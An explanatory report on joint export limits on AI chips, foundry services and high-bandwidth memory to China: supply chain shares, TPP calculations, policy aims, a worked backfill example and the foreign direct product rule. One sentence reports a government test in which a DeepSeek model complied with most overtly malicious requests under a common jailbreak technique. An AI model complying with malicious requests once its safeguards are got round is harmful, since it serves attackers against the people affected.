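# Joint limits on AI chip sales and foundry services to China by the United States, Taiwan and South Korea

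## What does China need from American, Taiwanese and Korean companies to get advanced AI chips?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. American companies design most of the advanced ones, one Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and two South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese companies also work at each of these stages, but their products cannot yet replace those of the leading companies. Chinese AI developers have therefore relied on foreign suppliers for much of their computing power, or compute.

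Since October 2022 the United States has restricted that supply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export controls. When it revised the first of these rules a year later, BIS (2023) said it was restricting advanced chips because China wants them for AI models that would help it overtake the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Taiwan and South Korea have their own export controls, though no treaty binds the three together. American law also covers many goods that Taiwanese and South Korean factories make with American technology.

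Nvidia's H200 is a convenient chip to follow from design to data centre. It dates from 2024 and is no longer Nvidia's best. It is the reference chip in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the current American policy on selling such chips to China.

### How an H200 comes together

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H200 but owns no factory that could make it. The design is a set of files that specify where tens of billions of transistors go and how they are wired together. AMD, also American, is Nvidia's nearest rival, and BIS puts its MI325X in the same class as the H200. China has plenty of chip designers, the best known being Huawei's chip arm, but they too have no chips to sell until a factory agrees to make their designs.

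That factory is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The H200's foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. A foundry prints many copies of a design onto a round wafer of silicon, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The die that does the calculating in an AI chip is the logic die. According to EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, an unofficial specification page, the H200's logic die measures 814 square millimetres (the area of a square just under three centimetres on a side), has 80 billion transistors and is made with a 4-nanometre process. "4-nanometre" is the node, or generation of the manufacturing process. Node names once matched a length on the chip and are now more like model numbers, but a smaller number still means a newer process, whose chips fit more transistors into the same area and use less electricity per calculation.

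TSMC has about three quarters of the world's foundry business. The market tracker Counterpoint put its share at 75% in the third quarter of 2026 (Lahiri, *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026). TrendForce, another tracker, put TSMC at 72.5% in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), Samsung at 5.9% and China's largest foundry, SMIC, at 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

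These percentages cover chips of every kind, including cheap ones made on old nodes for cars and household appliances, so SMIC's 5% doesn't show how many H200-class dies it could make. Samsung, and Intel in the United States, also make chips at nodes comparable to the H200's. TSMC also manufactures outside Taiwan. Its Arizona plant already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, according to Lahiri.

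A logic die stores very little data. EvoKernel lists 50 megabytes of shared cache on the H200's die, while a large AI model takes up many gigabytes. The die therefore has to read the model's numbers from outside memory, and it can't calculate while it waits for them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this wait. Memory makers stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and sell the stacks for mounting right next to the logic die. An H200 has six stacks. According to Nvidia, they hold a total of 141 gigabytes and supply data to the die at 4.8 terabytes per second.

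South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make essentially all of the world's HBM. The two Korean companies had a combined share of 83% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 79% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. SK hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% over that year, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. No Chinese company appears in the HBM figures. One, CXMT, appears in the figures for DRAM as a whole, where its share rose from 4% to 10% over the same year and then slipped to 9%. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to fall further as the Korean makers begin to ship HBM4, the next generation of stacks, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

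Advanced packaging then joins the logic die to the memory. The packager sets the die and the six memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon, whose wiring is much finer than a circuit board's, and mounts the slab on a base that connects it to the rest of the system. TSMC does this itself under the name CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Outside packaging and test companies, called OSATs, also do some of this work; two large ones are ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. The foundry figures don't list packaging separately, but Lahiri lists new CoWoS capacity among the reasons for TSMC's revenue growth, so the 75% already includes some of it.

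The last step is assembling the server. Nvidia sells the H200 on boards of four or eight chips, and partner companies add ordinary processors, power supplies, cooling and networking. Server assembly is the least scarce skill in the chain. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell the finished servers, but China also has large server makers of its own.

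These are the latest Counterpoint figures given by Lahiri, Counterpoint Research and The Korea Times for the two stages with published shares and for DRAM as a whole. A dash means Counterpoint gives no figure for the company in that market.

| Company | Home | Foundry, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 75% | – | – |
| Samsung | South Korea | about 6.4% | 33% | 38% |
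| SK hynix | South Korea | – | 50% | 29% |
| Micron | United States | – | 18% | 21% |
| SMIC | China | about 5% | – | – |
| UMC | Taiwan | about 4% | – | – |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | about 3% | – | – |
| CXMT | China | – | – | 9% |

### Three things a supplier can withhold

A Chinese company that wants advanced AI chips can go shopping at three different points in this chain, and each has a different seller.

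The simplest option is to buy finished chips, either loose or already installed in servers. The buyer gets the design, die, memory and packaging together, and the seller is American even though Asian factories did most of the physical work. Around the end of 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about US$27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. Those orders were worth about US$54 billion.

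A Chinese company that buys foundry service sends its own chip design to TSMC or Samsung and gets dies back, so it does not need to buy chips from an American company. It is paying for the factory's skill and for time on chip-making equipment that it could not buy for itself. Packaging is included here because TSMC sells both services and American rules treat them together. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers checks by foundries and by packaging and test companies.

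A Chinese company that already has logic dies, whatever their source, still needs separate HBM stacks to put beside them, most likely from SK hynix or Samsung. The United States extended its export controls to HBM in December 2024, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rule. The same package made over 140 additions to the Entity List, the American list of organisations to which specified goods may not go without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing, Entity List Designations*. Sales of memory and of finished chips overlap, since every H200 that enters China contains six HBM stacks.

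A company can also rent chips through remote access, which means using them over a network in another country's data centre without owning or importing them. Chinese users may still get the computing power even if a supplier refuses China all three goods. The November 2026 American rule targets this arrangement and sets its limit in a unit used in most of the chip controls.

### Total processing performance

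The unit is total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's calculating power:

**TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation**

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Chips get through more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, and the multiplication roughly cancels that advantage out. The regulation's own example, in a reprint by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), is a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 300 × 16 = 4,800. That figure is also one of the lines that BIS drew in October 2023: a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under control whatever its size, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out. (The regulation also counts in "MacTOPS", trillions of multiply-and-add steps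 per second. One such step is two operations, so the formula can equally read 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.)

The Gomsa reprint contains two further instructions that matter for the H200. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. The calculation also uses "dense" performance, meaning the chip's speed without sparsity, a shortcut in Nvidia's chips that skips some multiplications when enough of a model's numbers are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with sparsity switched on.

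Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200 at 8 bits, and a footnote in the data sheet from Nvidia (2023) marks this as a figure with sparsity. For the older H100, which has the same 8-bit figure, Nvidia states that performance without sparsity is half as high. So:

- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits
- 1,979 × 8 = **15,832 TPP**

The 16-bit figures give the same result, because the speed halves as the bit length doubles. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 4,288, which is not used because the rules call for the highest value.

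The instruction to calculate TPP from dense performance determines whether the H200 can qualify for case-by-case review. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS reviews applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets further conditions. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. If its TPP were calculated from the advertised performance figure, it would be 31,664, which is above the limit.

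The rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), applies the same unit to whole data centres. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains it, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the H200's rating gives

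12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

A total of 758 H200s just exceeds the limit. That many chips would need 95 servers of eight chips each and cost roughly US$20 million at the iTnews price. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 chips. The 2 million H200s on order from China would have been more than 2,600 times the limit.

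TPP does not measure memory. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to the H100's 3.35. In Nvidia's own test, this better memory let an H200 run Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as an H100. The H200 was processing larger batches of requests, which its larger memory allows. The January 2026 policy presumably sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth because TPP does not capture this difference.

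### Main steps, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** The Bureau of Industry and Security releases its first controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment for China.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS announces wider chip controls, with thresholds in TPP.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS releases controls on high-bandwidth memory and a large set of Entity List additions.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.
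- **16 January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its rule on checks by foundries and packaging and test companies.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The National Law Review.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces H200 sales to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as iTnews reported.
- **15 January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security moves H200-class exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
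- **16 November 2026:** BIS releases its rule on remote access and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

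## Why withhold chips, foundry service and memory together?

People who want to limit China's supply of AI chips give at least four reasons. They want to keep the chips from the Chinese military, keep an American lead in AI, have something to bargain with, or gain time for safety work and perhaps for an international agreement. Many advocates give several of these reasons, even though the four don't all support the same policy.

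### What the limits are for

The official reason for the controls is military. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules for foundries in January 2025, it wrote that large AI models could improve weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and advanced conventional weapons, and could make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate. Such models need a lot of computing power, so BIS controls the chips. The bureau also cited China's export of surveillance technology. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods that could undermine American foreign policy and counts human rights as part of that policy.

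Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, also told NPR in November 2026 that China's military and intelligence services will use American chips against American interests. *Business opportunity or security threat?* (Myre, 2026) also reported on a list of licence requests that a House committee had just released. By May 2026 Washington had cleared Chinese companies to buy almost 900,000 advanced chips. Those companies included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

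China's army doesn't need to buy chips to get AI. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, the army already buys commercial AI systems, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If that is how it gets its AI, licensing chip sales only to civilian buyers won't serve the military aim, and that aim becomes a reason to limit supply to the whole country.

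Anthropic is also the most explicit advocate of the second aim, an American lead. It thinks that tighter limits on chips and measures against the copying of American models could put American AI 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the lead should be as large as possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the reasoning in early 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips. If China could get that many too, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He added that he wanted to deny China military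 dominance, not the benefits of AI in science or medicine.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in this aim, but others share the aim. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls compute China's main chokepoint in AI and export controls the way to keep it one. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026), even the White House and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favored selling chips, wanted to preserve an American lead. They argued that dependence on American technology would hold China back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, traces the aim to a worry in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI. It says the focus then narrowed to China and the goal expanded from preventing misuse to slowing the country down.

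The third aim is bargaining power. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The Trump administration's handling of chips suggests a more immediate kind of bargaining. Outlook India's *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War* describes semiconductors, tariffs and rare earths as among the expected subjects of President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. BIS released its remote-access rule just before the meeting, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* interprets the rule as calibrated to tighten the limits without antagonising China too much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives only one aim, which is to stop buyers from using foreign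 data centres to get round existing restrictions on sensitive technology.

The fourth aim is to gain time, and it comes in two versions. In Anthropic's version, the time is for safety work. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions, and cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

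In the other version, the chip supply is used to enforce a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries jointly monitor chip production, and argues that this is feasible because so few companies make the parts. Countries that didn't join could lose the right to rent chips in member countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a similar scheme that would track chips, apply a presumption of denial to transfers outside the agreement, and halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. Both schemes rely on the concentrated supply that makes the present limits possible, but they would also bind American developers.

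### Where the aims conflict

Bargaining conflicts most directly with keeping the lead. A government can bargain only with chips it is willing to let China buy, because Beijing has no reason to offer anything to end a ban that Washington would never lift. But every chip China buys adds to its computing power. Chhabra warned the senators against a deal in which America supplies its most advanced technology while Chinese officials hand out licences for minerals, rare earths and magnets. He thought China would honour such a deal only until it could make the technology itself.

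A developer who is 18 months ahead could spend a year on safety testing and still be first, but that would use up most of the lead. Amodei's essay describes a different use for the lead. AI systems will help to build better AI systems, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one, but only if the leader keeps going at full speed. Anthropic's 2026 paper describes both breathing room and a lead that keeps growing, and it is hard to see how a developer could use the same months for both.

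An agreement to slow AI development raises a further difficulty, because a country that is far behind may not want to freeze its position. Anthropic has written, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic believes that talks with China go best when America is well ahead. That could be right if Beijing expects to fall further behind without a deal, but it could be wrong if Beijing refuses to lock in its disadvantage. Neither possibility has been tested. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that after Washington allowed limited H200 sales, Beijing discouraged its own developers from buying the chips in order to steer demand to Chinese ones. Lawfare concludes that China is not in an all-out sprint to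 build human-level AI. If so, an American slowdown would have needed less protection from Chinese competition than American developers have long claimed.

The lead, and any time it provides, depend on how much computing power China has in total. So does the military aim, if the army uses civilian models. It therefore helps to work out how that total changes when one supplier stops selling, and when all of them do.

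### Four routes and a bottleneck

China's new computing power in a given year is a sum:

**new computing power = chips bought + Chinese designs made abroad + chips made at home + chips smuggled or rented**

The home-made part has its own rule. A finished AI chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another:

**made at home = the smallest of logic dies, memory and packaging**

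Here, each input is measured by how many finished chips it can supply. An H200 takes six memory stacks, so 2,400 stacks are enough for 400 H200s, no matter how many logic dies are available.

The United States added memory to its export controls late. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted logic chips but left Chinese companies free to acquire high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in huge volumes. Huawei got its HBM from the same three makers as Nvidia, and most of it from Samsung. The analyst Dylan Patel estimated that memory accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

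The three suppliers therefore control different parts of China's supply of AI chips. American designers sell most of the chips that China buys, Taiwan's TSMC is the obvious place to have Chinese designs made, and Korean memory could let China make more chips at home. If one of them withholds its product, sales by another may replace part of what China lost. American officials worried about this substitution, known as backfill, from early on. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2024 that when she set the rules she had to make sure China couldn't simply buy the same things from Japan, Korea or Europe. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory and chip-making equipment.

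Members of Congress have written bills to address nearly every route by which China could get AI computing power. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four. The AI Overwatch Act covers chip sales, the Chip Security Act covers diversion, the Match Act covers equipment China could use to make chips at home, and the Remote Access Security Act covers rented computing. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the first three into the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access. BIS rules already covered foundry services and memory, and the agency's November rule tightened the foundry controls again, according to The National Law Review.

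### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and kept simple. They are in thousands of chips a year, so 1,000 means a million chips.

At the start, China buys 1,000 chips, has 300 of its own designs made abroad, makes 400 at home, and gets 200 by smuggling or renting. It has plenty of packaging and enough logic dies to make 800 chips at home, but only enough memory for 400. Foreign memory makers are already withholding HBM, so that memory comes from Chinese makers and old stocks.

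| What the suppliers do | Bought | Made abroad | Made at home | Smuggled or rented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and foundry service | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 200 | **1,900** |
| Stop chip sales only; foreign foundries take more Chinese orders | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | **1,600** |
| Stop foundry service only | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 200 | **1,600** |
| Stop both | 0 | 0 | 400 | 200 | **600** |
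| Stop both, but sell memory | 0 | 0 | 800 | 200 | **1,000** |

China loses 300 if only chip sales stop, and the same if only foundry service stops. If both stop, it loses 1,300, more than twice the sum of the two separate losses.

The extra 700 chips are the backfill, the additional chips China gets from foreign foundries when only chip sales stop. In that case, China loses 1,000 bought chips but gains 700 foundry-made ones. Stopping foundry service as well prevents that gain. The joint cut always exceeds the sum of the separate cuts by the amount of backfill it prevents. If the foundries had no room for more Chinese orders, there would be no backfill, and the joint cut would equal the sum of the separate ones.

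In the last row, HBM sales let China finish the 400 logic dies that were waiting for memory, so domestic output doubles without any more logic dies. Selling more memory than that would add nothing, because logic would then be the limit. If China had logic dies for only 400 chips, selling it memory would not raise output. The value of withholding memory therefore depends on whether Chinese factories make more logic dies than China has memory for.

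Withholding memory also gives some protection when dies get past the foundry controls. BIS warned in its January 2025 rule that a customer could order dies from a foundry and have another company package them into a chip above the legal limits. If 500 such dies reached China without memory, China would have logic for 1,300 chips but could still finish only 400. It could finish all 1,300 if HBM were freely on sale.

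On paper, American policy since January 2026 looks most like the third row. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews exports of H200-class chips case by case, while foundry service and memory remain under tight control. But Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s to China, so the actual situation is somewhat closer to the fourth row, even without a new ban.

### How fast each route can grow

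The case for acting together depends mostly on the 700 additional foreign-made chips, which is also the easiest number to doubt. *How to Catch a GPU* describes TSMC's advanced packaging as having no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Chinese designers would have to compete for that capacity with Nvidia and TSMC's other customers, and they would need designs suited to TSMC's process before they could place an order, so they might get few additional chips in the first year. But if Nvidia could no longer sell to China, some of the capacity it had used for those sales might become free. The case for acting together is therefore probably stronger over several years than over one.

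The example also assumes that purchases stay at 1,000 when foundry service stops. If Chinese companies could buy 300 more chips instead, stopping foundry service alone would achieve nothing, and the surplus from joint action would rise from 700 to 1,000. Their H200 orders around the end of 2025 far exceeded Nvidia's stock, which suggests that they wanted to buy more. But Beijing has also discouraged H200 purchases, and an American ban has very little effect on China's supply if China has already decided not to buy the chips.

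The table's assumption most favourable to the limits is that smuggling and renting stay at 200 in every row, although closing the other routes would make both more attractive. If they tripled to 600, the total with sales and foundry service both stopped would be 1,000 instead of 600. Amodei argued that smuggling has a natural ceiling, because a trade worth US$1 billion can be hidden but one worth US$10 billion hardly can. At US$27,000 a chip, those sums would buy about 37,000 and 370,000 H200s. American prosecutors have since charged three people with diverting servers worth US$2.5 billion, more than the lower figure, in a single alleged scheme that Anthropic cites.

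Renting is not limited in this way, since nobody has to hide it where it is legal. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Without a limit on remote access, rented chips could quickly replace much of what the other measures removed, because the data centres already exist.

### Chips of unequal quality

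Counting American-designed and Chinese-made chips together makes sense only if they are roughly equal in capability. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the H200 only marginally ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Both can be true because the H200 is no longer the best American chip. Whether the chips can be counted together therefore depends on which ones are on sale.

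Suppose that every Chinese design, wherever it is made, is worth half a bought chip. The starting total is then equivalent to 1,550 bought chips. Stopping sales alone reduces it to 900, stopping foundry service alone to 1,400, and stopping both to 400. The joint cut of 1,150 still exceeds the sum of the separate cuts, 800, but the surplus has fallen from 700 to 350. When Chinese designs are worse, the backfill is worth less, so there is less to gain from preventing it.

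The rule of the smallest input is also too strict. A Chinese company that is short of good memory can use slower memory and sell a worse chip, whose logic die spends more time waiting for data. So a memory shortage may partly reduce the quality of the chips instead of their number. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on chip controls, one speaker pointed out that Huawei's published plans had the next year's chip performing worse than the current one, which is very unusual in this industry. Counts of Chinese chips from different years are therefore hard to compare.

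### From fewer chips to weaker models

The table shows only new chips per year, but developers also use chips they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the working life of an AI chip at a few years. If it is four years, and China has been getting 1,900 chips a year for at least that long, it has 7,600 in use. If supply then drops to 600 a year, China will have 6,300 after one year and 2,400 after four. New supply falls 68%, but the total in use falls only 17% in the first year. The effect would come sooner if each year's chips were much better or more numerous than the previous year's, because the old stock would then matter less.

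Developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year. An earlier estimate by his team, for better algorithms alone, was 1.68. These rates can be used to roughly convert a loss of chips into a delay. A drop from 1,900 to 600 is a factor of about 3.2, which a developer makes up in ten months at a fourfold yearly improvement and in about 27 months at 1.68. The chip numbers are invented, so these delays are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on the rate of improvement. They also show why a cut in chips delays a developer but doesn't by itself put any particular model permanently out of reach.

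The delay could be longer than ten months for two reasons. Amodei's factor of four includes better hardware, which the limits would withhold. Anthropic also argues, plausibly, that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which require chips, so a developer with fewer chips also improves its algorithms more slowly. But copying could shorten the delay. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, and get part of the result without doing all of the research. Anthropic names this as one of the main reasons they have stayed close to American developers.

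The effect of a shortage also depends on who bears it. Developers use chips both to train models and to serve customers, so a company short of chips could turn customers away to keep its largest training run going. Its best model would then be no worse, and the shortage would appear first as slower service and higher prices. The Chinese government could likewise give the army priority for the remaining chips. A cut from 1,900 to 600 would hurt China's commercial AI considerably but might have very little effect on a military programme that needed only 50.

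## How can American law bind a chip made in Taiwan or South Korea?

A Taiwanese foundry needs an American licence to ship a chip to Shanghai only if the chip is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations that BIS enforces. A chip can come under them because of where it is, what it contains or how it was made. Even then, whether the shipment needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination, the buyer and the use.

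### Origin, content and production

Anything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is an American-made product anywhere in the world, even when a Malaysian owner resells it. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but case-by-case review covers only H200-class chips shipped to China from the United States. If Nvidia sent the same chips straight from Taiwan, the Bureau of Industry and Security would still apply a presumption of denial.

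A foreign product can also come under the EAR because of its American contents. American parts must make up more than 25% of the product's value for most destinations, including China, and more than 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide from a Japanese seller of compliance software. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination count. A US$1 million Korean machine sold to China would therefore be subject to the EAR if it contained US$300,000 of such parts, but not if it contained US$200,000. A logic die contains no American parts, so this test does very little to restrict foundries.

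The foreign direct product rule depends on how the factory made the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* gives two ways to meet the production test:

- The product is the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- The product comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or from a plant with a major component that is.

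The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate result of using the technology. A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can bring a factory's output under the rule. Hamamoto points out that even a Japanese-built machine counts if its maker built it directly from the specified American technology.

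A factory that meets the production test doesn't need a licence for everything it sells. Each version of the rule covers only particular combinations of goods, destinations, buyers and uses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Most versions that matter for AI chips also apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted buyer, destination or use, which includes having reason to know.

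### The main versions of the rule

| Version | Since | Goods that meet the production test | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (footnote 1) | May 2020, wider from August 2020 | Any | A footnote 1 company is a party to the sale, or the goods will go into something it makes, buys or orders |
| Advanced computing | October 2022, wider from November 2023 | AI chips and computers above set performance limits | The goods are going to China or certain other countries, or to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent |
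| Supercomputer | October 2022 | Any | The goods will help to build, run or maintain a supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Listed AI and supercomputing companies (footnote 4) | October 2022, more companies from October 2023 | Any | As for Huawei, but with a footnote 4 company |
| Chip-making equipment (including footnote 5) | December 2024 | Specified equipment | The equipment is going to China or certain other countries, to a footnote 5 company, or to certain advanced chip factories |

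The footnotes appear beside a company's name on the Entity List. A listing without one of them doesn't extend American law to additional foreign-made goods.

The Huawei version of the rule covers more than AI chips. In 2020 and 2021 Seagate, an American company, supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million hard disk drives worth US$1.1 billion. Seagate had made the drives overseas with equipment that was a direct product of American technology, and it settled with BIS for US$300 million in April 2023. Hamamoto gives these figures without naming the company.

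The Bureau of Industry and Security first attached footnote 4 to 28 Chinese organisations in October 2022. A year later it added 13 Chinese companies that develop advanced chips, partly, it said, to help foundries avoid breaking the rules by accident. A foundry that uses American equipment needs a licence to fill an order from any of these companies, whatever the chip's performance.

The advanced computing version also applies to Chinese companies abroad. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China still needs a licence for these chips at a site in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, Mondaq reports. The AI Diffusion Rule had extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, and BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. However, BIS did not enforce that extension in full. It applied the requirement only to certain countries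 and to companies headquartered in China or a few other places, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The equipment version of the rule has an extra production test, which a machine can meet by containing a single chip from a factory that uses American technology. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (March 2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concluded that this covers effectively every chip in the world. But companies based in 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, can generally ship such equipment from their home countries without this American licence. South Korea was not exempt, though CSIS thought it might be if it adopted equivalent controls.

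### Goods, buyers and uses

American export controls can apply to goods, buyers or uses, and lawyers call these list-based, end-user and end-use controls. An advanced AI chip needs a licence for China whoever buys it, because its type is on the Commerce Control List. An ordinary controller chip's performance does not put it on that list, but a foundry that uses American equipment needs a licence if Huawei orders the chip. The same chip also needs a licence if a Chinese university that is not a restricted buyer wants it for a supercomputer. The United States controls services too, so Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China even when the work involves no American goods.

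Category 3A090 on the Commerce Control List covers AI chips. It uses total processing performance (TPP) and a second measure:

**performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres**

Only dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface, count towards the area. A data-centre chip falls into 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
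|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips that nobody designs or markets for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4. It would be in 3A090.a on either measure. Density matters more for smaller chips. With a limit on TPP alone, a designer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and a buyer could connect them in a server. BIS added the density limits in October 2023, after learning that chips outside the original controls could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. Nvidia had been selling China slightly weaker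 chips such as the H800, on which DeepSeek trained its R1 model, according to CSIS.

### A chip designed in Shanghai

Suppose a company in Shanghai uses American software to design an AI chip for data centres and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. The chip performs 500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, and its logic die measures 600 square millimetres.

1. The chip is not American-made and contains no American parts, so neither origin nor content brings it under the EAR.
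2. TSMC uses American machines on its production lines. If an essential machine is a direct product of the specified American technology, the chip meets the production test.
3. Its TPP is 500 × 8 = 4,000, and its performance density is 4,000 ÷ 600 ≈ 6.7. The TPP is below 4,800, but a density above 5.92 puts the chip in 3A090.a.
4. TSMC knows that the chip is going to Shanghai, which satisfies the destination condition.
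5. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, and whoever ships it needs a licence. Because it would leave from Taiwan, BIS would presume denial.

The American design software matters before TSMC has made anything. Its immediate product is the chip design, and the rule also covers technology that a company headquartered in China develops for making a chip. The design files themselves can therefore come under the EAR.

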